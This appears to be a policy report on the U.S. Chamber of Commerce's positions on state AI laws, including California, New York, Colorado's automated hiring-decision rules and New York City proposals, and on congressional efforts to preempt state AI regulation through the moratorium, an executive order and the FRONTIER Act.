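State bills on frontier models have little direct effect on small businesses. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, pointed out to industry critics that the largest developers had already promised to test for such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and not by how people used them. His objection resembles the second of the AI Commission's five pillars.

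Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and its strictest requirements apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce, a separate organisation, opposed both bills. Crenshaw and Richards, writing seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, mentioned neither. Their complaint about California concerned the privacy agency's ADMT rules.

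They did criticise a New York bill, apparently the RAISE Act, saying it "aims to hamper AI investment". It, too, required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers, and its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, defended it much as Wiener had defended SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. By October 2026 the Chamber was using the RAISE Act as an argument against further rules. Tomkowitz told New York City's council that it should consider whether it needed its own law when the state already had one.

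Virginia's HB 2094, which was closer to Colorado's law, would have required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its supporters thought that discrimination law alone would not protect people who never learned that software had rejected them. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025, saying that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would burden small firms and startups. Crenshaw and Richards welcomed its defeat. Youngkin's reasons were very close to the Chamber's, but they were also common among business groups and Republican governors, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the Chamber influenced him.

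### Colorado: one applicant and three requests

Colorado's first law covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as one on a job or a loan, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Its sponsors wanted companies to look for discrimination before anyone had to prove it in court. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but stated reservations, including the risk of a patchwork of state laws. Legislators later postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect.

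The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules* explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to people who have had a decision go against them. FPF, a privacy think tank, traces several of the changes to a working group that Polis convened. The Chamber got a much narrower law, but the old law had many other critics.

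The attorney general's office then had to write detailed rules before January 2027. The Chamber responded to the office's August 2026 draft with a long comment, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026). An example shows the effect of three of the Chamber's requests. Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a bookkeeping job. The employer's software scores her at 38 out of 100, partly because a data broker's record wrongly shows that she spent two years out of work. A recruiter sees the score, reads her CV, talks to her on the phone and turns her down.

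**The "substantial factor" test.** The Act applies only if the score "materially influenced" the decision, meaning it affected the outcome and was more than a negligible (*de minimis*) factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings. Under Standard 1, a factor is negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, any factor short of a "substantial factor" is negligible, and an employer can point to other evidence that played a significantly larger role. The choice would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

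Crenshaw asked for Standard 2. Standard 1 would cover the decision even if the recruiter relied mostly on the phone call and the CV and gave the score perhaps a fifth of the weight. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the score was too minor to count. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would have no right under the Act to a disclosure, a correction or a review, and she might never learn that there was a score.

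Crenshaw reasons that a recruiter who agrees with the software may have reached the same view independently, so agreement doesn't prove causation. That is true, but it is hard to know how a recruiter would have read a CV without first seeing a 38 beside it. Standard 1 also seems closer to the statute, since few people would call a fifth of a decision negligible. In July, before the draft came out, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), a joint filing by two consumer groups and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged the state not to exempt decisions in which a person merely acts as a "rubber stamp".

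The department adopted Standard 2 in its October draft, which Crenshaw (2026) welcomed in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. But the department kept a presumption that a score had influenced the decision if the decision-maker reviewed the score and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw wanted a test based on the reviewer's authority and independent work instead.

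**AI-assisted human review.** If the Act covers her case, the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider it, to the extent commercially reasonable. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) barred ADMT from assisting in this review. Crenshaw asked the department to remove the ban, which he argued would make reviews slow and expensive for companies handling thousands of them. He also argued that "meaningful" need not mean "exclusively human".

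Under the ban, the reviewer could still have had a program summarise the applicant's file, because the Act doesn't count software as ADMT if people use it solely to summarise, organise or translate information. The Chamber's request would also have let the reviewer consult software that scores or recommends. That might help if the tool had the corrected work history, but a reviewer who starts from a second low score may not look much further. The July comments by EPIC and its partners did not address AI assistance in reviews.

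The August draft would give the employer 45 days to finish the review and require it to suspend the rejection in the meantime "where possible". Crenshaw wanted exceptions for time-sensitive decisions and mentioned delays to hiring. Time may matter more to the applicant, because, as EPIC and its partners had pointed out, someone else usually has the job by the time a company corrects its mistake.

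**Data sources by category.** The applicant can also ask where the employer's data came from. Under the August draft, she would learn the names of the data broker and any company further back in the chain. The Chamber wanted employers to name only categories, such as "public records" or "consumer reporting agencies". She could then still correct the employer's copy, but she wouldn't know which broker to ask to fix her record, and the same error might count against her when she applied elsewhere. EPIC and its partners argued that a vague disclosure can be as useless as none.

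The practical objection has some merit. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, warned that companies may need details about the data's origin that vendors don't currently give them. But an employer knows whom it bought data from, and federal law already requires it to name the agency when it rejects someone because of a background report. So the Chamber's claim that naming suppliers would expose trade secrets is hard to accept for at least some of them. The department still required names in October. Crenshaw then suggested, as a fallback, naming only the direct supplier, which would solve most of the practical problem and give the applicant somewhere to start.

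Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19. In Staney's account, the rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they could disagree with the software. Our applicant's employer would therefore need records of the phone call and the reading of the CV, and could struggle to avoid the Act's requirements without them.

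Employers had six weeks to prepare, though the Chamber had asked for at least twelve months. The department had offered only a statement that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that other business groups also complained about the deadline. Consumer advocates objected too, with EPIC telling the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

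### The Chamber on AI in hiring

The Chamber generally holds that AI makes hiring faster and can make it fairer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), on New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools, called AI "essential" to reviewing and vetting applicants. In Colorado, the Chamber argued that AI can reduce human bias. That is possible, since a company can test software on thousands of applications more easily than it can test its managers. But someone has to run those tests, and the Chamber has often opposed rules that would require them or help applicants find out what happened to their applications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked California's Civil Rights Council to stop work on its rules for automated employment decisions. The council went ahead, and the rules took effect in October 2025.

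The Chamber also wants to distinguish decisions about jobs from routine workplace management. In Colorado it asked the department to make clear that tools for scheduling, attendance and similar tasks are not covered. Workers do not need a formal disclosure when software moves a shift by an hour. The Chamber also listed performance tracking as routine, but that is harder to exempt because the records can later be used to decide who gets promoted or dismissed. EPIC and its partners wanted the rules to cover the ranking of workers for layoffs, entry to leadership programmes and eligibility for remote work.

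The Chamber also asked for an exclusion for software that applies fixed criteria set by people, such as an employer's rule to reject everyone with less than five years' experience. Even though a person chose that rule, an applicant could lose the job because the software miscounted their years.

Arnold & Porter report that Connecticut's 2026 law stops employers from using automated decision-making technology as a defence against discrimination claims. It also lets courts take account of testing for bias, which gives employers a reason to test. When the Chamber asked Colorado to limit its definitions, it described Connecticut's as narrower.

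### New York City, October 2026

The New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI proposals on October 5, 2026. In written testimony, Tomkowitz warned that the definitions of terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" were broad enough to cover customer service tools and ordinary office software. One bill, Introduction 2602, would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone could market, sell or deploy them. Tomkowitz objected that this could amount to advance approval, even for low-risk products, and instead proposed risk assessments and documentation for clearly defined high-risk uses. Companies would then do much of the checking themselves, so the city would lose the independence that outside validation is meant to provide.

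The Chamber also opposed bounties for whistleblowers and a private right of action, which lets individuals as well as officials sue over a violation. Tomkowitz argued that both could encourage speculative lawsuits without making AI safer. Private lawsuits include weak cases as well as good ones, but without them a person harmed by a violation depends on a city agency having the staff and the will to act.

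The Chamber was more favourable to other proposals. It backed transparency about AI incidents, provided companies had enough time to check the facts, and carefully targeted rules on harmful deepfakes. It also supported emergency planning by the city and protection for employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith, but not payments to whistleblowers. The argument for paying them is that people who expose an employer may struggle to find work again, even if the employer can't legally dismiss them. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2010, when it told the SEC to reward people whose tips lead to large penalties.

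## The campaign for a federal law overriding state AI laws

Since June 2025, the Chamber has campaigned for Congress to override state AI laws, which would spare it from fighting them one at a time. Congress's three main options are to pause enforcement of state laws without replacing them, replace them with a full federal standard, or set a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

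### One audit rule under each kind of preemption

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a law on frontier models, in May 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state could go further and make developers pay for an outside audit before every new model release.

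| What Congress does | What happens to the state's rule | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses enforcement of state AI laws | It stays on the books, but officials can't enforce it until the pause ends | No audit |
| Sets a full federal standard of one audit a year | It has no effect | One audit a year |
| Sets a federal floor of one audit a year | It survives, because it is stricter | One audit a year and one before each release |

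The Chamber objects to a patchwork of state AI laws, which is an argument for a full federal standard, but the first proposal it campaigned for was a pause on those laws. A pause suits companies that want no audits, while companies that can accept audits but want a single set of rules need the full standard.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions in their budget bill. The moratorium exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology or made it easier to use. Putting it in the budget bill made it easier to pass, because the Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote.

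Richards (2025) argued on June 6 that the moratorium would give Congress "breathing room" to write a targeted framework. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent Senate leaders a coalition letter signed by more than 180 organisations, none of them an AI company or a national technology association. All but six were state and local groups, mostly chambers of commerce, from places such as Opelika, Alabama, and Sweet Home, Oregon. The six national signers were the Chamber itself and groups representing career colleges, oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and food equipment makers.

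The list supports the Chamber's claim that businesses outside the technology industry care about AI laws. It is weaker evidence of what individual firms think, since a local chamber can sign without asking its members.

The signers' best argument was that state AI laws would restrict the products sold even in states that pass none, because companies prefer to sell one product nationwide and will build it to satisfy the states that do regulate. They also cited a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which is less useful because it does not estimate the cost of state laws. They said the moratorium would give Congress time to adopt rules "as necessary", which left open whether it would adopt any.

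Other business groups made a similar request. In a letter published by U.S. Black Chambers (2025), signers including the head of Women Impacting Public Policy argued that policymakers needed time to gather data and consult small firms.

The Senate had to change the text, because its rules keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million federal broadband fund. A large state could have turned the money down and kept its laws, so this version could not guarantee the uniformity the Chamber wanted.

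On June 29, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this condition would cancel much of the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day.

That same day Bradley (2025), the Chamber's chief policy officer, rejected the word "ban" and called the pause a "national learning period". He did not say how many years it should last. The name is a little odd, because Congress would learn less about state AI laws if no state could enforce them. Colorado's and California's rules could have shown what compliance costs, which the Chamber has had to estimate with a model.

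The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

### The defence bill and the executive order

By November, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. The same month, Crenshaw and Richards published their case for a single federal framework.

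Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing preemption. Other critics did the same in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), citing a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. That result counts against pausing state laws without setting federal rules, but less against a federal standard, which could provide such rules. Negotiators left preemption out of the text they released on December 7.

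Four days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, much as Cruz had tried to do through legislation.

The Chamber praised the order the same day, but Crenshaw added that Congress had to pass a federal framework "to make permanent" a consistent national policy (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). He had good reason to want a statute. A president can tell government lawyers to sue a state, but the state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it, and the next president can revoke the order. EPIC went further and contended that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).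 That is true of an order with no statute behind it, but Congress can give an agency the power to make rules that displace state law.

### What the Chamber wants Congress to pass

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In its response, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) applauded the president's "vision for a single national AI framework" but did not say what the framework should require.

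The Chamber explained its position more fully on June 30, when Marty Durbin testified on its behalf to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. *Marty Durbin Written Testimony* (Durbin, 2026) lists seven principles. Durbin wrote that Congress should prevent conflicting state laws, use existing law before writing new rules, and reserve stricter safeguards for high-impact uses such as health care, housing and employment. He also wrote that it should promote open-source AI, partnerships between government and industry, training for workers, and American leadership abroad.

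Durbin's testimony on AI identified which state laws the Chamber wanted to remove but proposed no duties for frontier developers in their place. He did not say whether developers should have to publish safety plans, report accidents or submit to audits, or who should enforce such rules. He told Congress that voluntary standards often work better than "rigid mandates".

Durbin was much more specific about privacy. He urged the committee to advance the SECURE Data Act, which would limit how companies use personal data, give extra protection to sensitive data, and let people delete their data and opt out of some AI decisions. "Most importantly", he said, it would set a single national standard. The Chamber has wanted one for years, and in a 2024 statement to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee it cited earlier bills as precedents for broad preemption, including one that would have stopped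 states from keeping any law "related to the data privacy" of the companies it covered.

The privacy bill matters for AI because California's privacy agency wrote the state's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). If the federal standard displaced state privacy law as broadly as the Chamber has asked, it would probably displace those rules too, even if Congress never passed an AI law. Durbin said that more than 23 states had already adopted the approach on which the bill is based. Those states' laws therefore differ only modestly, and people in states with stricter laws would lose the most from a national standard.

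### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, before Durbin testified, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would have overridden California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, along with the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

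Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state laws it removed with federal requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and let licensed outside bodies audit them, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), state attorneys general could share enforcement with the federal government.

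Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the Commerce Department had proposed in 2024, and gives them more duties as they grow. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these steps:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents to the government.
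- Those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also follow a published safety framework and have an independent audit every year.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also let a licensed outside body assess their risks continuously.

The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks, and this time the preemption had no end date.

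The November elections gave Democrats a majority in the next House. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that switched to floor preemption. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to release the full text later. The stricter audit rule in the table above would be void under the July bill but could stand under the November outline. Before the outline came out, the July bill had only been introduced and referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, sponsors will have to introduce it again.

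The Chamber seems to have taken no public position on either bill. No headline on its article lists from June to August 2026 mentions them, and Durbin did not mention them when he discussed AI. In October, Tomkowitz told New York City's council to coordinate with state and federal efforts but did not mention a specific federal bill.

The Chamber's other positions suggest reasons both to support and to oppose the proposal. A single standard for frontier developers is the kind of consistency Durbin asked for, and the duties vary with size and risk. But the duties are mandatory, and several depend on rules the Commerce Department would write later. Tomkowitz objected to the city's bills because they also relied on rules to be written later, arguing that companies can't judge the cost of standards that don't yet exist.

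Another possible reason for the Chamber's silence is that the FRONTIER Act would do little for the businesses the Chamber usually talks about. It leaves states free to regulate companies that use AI, so a small firm that screens applicants with purchased software would still have to follow Colorado's hiring rules. That was already true of the July version, before Trahan proposed a floor.

### Other trade groups and AI companies

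CCIA also wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast, and so has the same weakness as the Chamber's cost model. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, criticised the audits in the June draft as a threat to trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked only for temporary preemption while Congress wrote a lasting framework. Among AI companies, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for preemption in March 2025, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed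 the ten-year moratorium that June and proposed a federal transparency rule for frontier developers instead.

### Would existing law fill the gap?

Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium in May 2025, partly because it would suspend state laws and Congress was offering nothing to replace them. Bradley and Richards replied that Americans would still be protected, because the FTC could act against unfair and deceptive practices and state attorneys general could enforce privacy, discrimination and consumer protection laws that applied to all technologies.

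The Chamber's reply is sound for some harms. If a lender's software rejected Black applicants because of their race, a state could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. But no general law requires a developer to hire an auditor or report that a model has escaped its controls, and few require an employer to tell applicants that software scored them. Existing law mostly applies after someone has noticed a harm. The Chamber also weakened its reply in October 2025, when it asked the White House to require proof of intent in most discrimination claims about AI models.

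Both men cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, as proof that Congress can act when it needs to. Existing federal law had not covered this harm well, and most states had passed their own laws on sexual deepfakes before Congress acted.

The FRONTIER Act would fill part of the gap, but perhaps not immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the bill would preempt state laws at once, while the market for outside assessments would take years to develop. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and then it would have to license the assessors. Congress could solve this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working.

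### Would Congress use the time?

The Chamber argued that Congress would keep working during a pause, and pointed to a bipartisan House task force and a Senate group. The Chamber's experience with privacy legislation suggests otherwise. It published a model bill in 2019, and seven years later Durbin was still asking Congress for a national privacy law. AI bills have also moved slowly. As of September 2026, none of the 11 that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026).

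If Congress paused state AI laws before passing a federal one, further delay of the federal law could become more likely. Companies that face different state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single standard, and they would have much less reason to do so once the state laws were suspended.

### Where development ends and use begins

More than a hundred consumer, labour, civil rights and safety groups signed Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. They accepted that some of the June draft was worthwhile but argued that its distinction between developing AI and using it would not work in practice. If a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to build a biological weapon, its developer has to train the model differently and could then argue that the state is regulating development. Even a weak case could deter an attorney general with a small budget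 from enforcing the law.

This is a serious objection to the June draft, though courts might have read "specifically regulating the development" more narrowly than the signers feared. The July bill addressed much of it by limiting preemption to a few duties concerning catastrophic risk and by protecting state laws on children and on the use of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, then backed the bill, according to Rep. Trahan's office. ARI still worried that loose drafting could affect laws that protect patients and consumers.

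The groups also claimed that states had avoided a patchwork by deliberately keeping their laws consistent. That is fair for the frontier AI laws, which closely resemble one another, but less so for the laws on automated decisions, where California and Colorado require different things at different times.

### Republicans who defend state powers

Some of the most damaging opposition came from Republicans, who controlled Congress. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium in June 2025. Blackburn worried about its effect on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. A year later, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". State legislators also argued, in a June 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), that even a three-year freeze would limit their ability to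 act while the technology was changing fast.

Bradley answered that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. Few of these Republicans would deny that Congress has this power, but they would still need a reason for Congress to use it. A better argument, made in the coalition letter, was that a state that chooses not to regulate AI may still be affected by California's laws. But many conservatives want their own states to pass AI laws, especially to protect children, and the moratorium would have stopped Tennessee as well as California from doing so.
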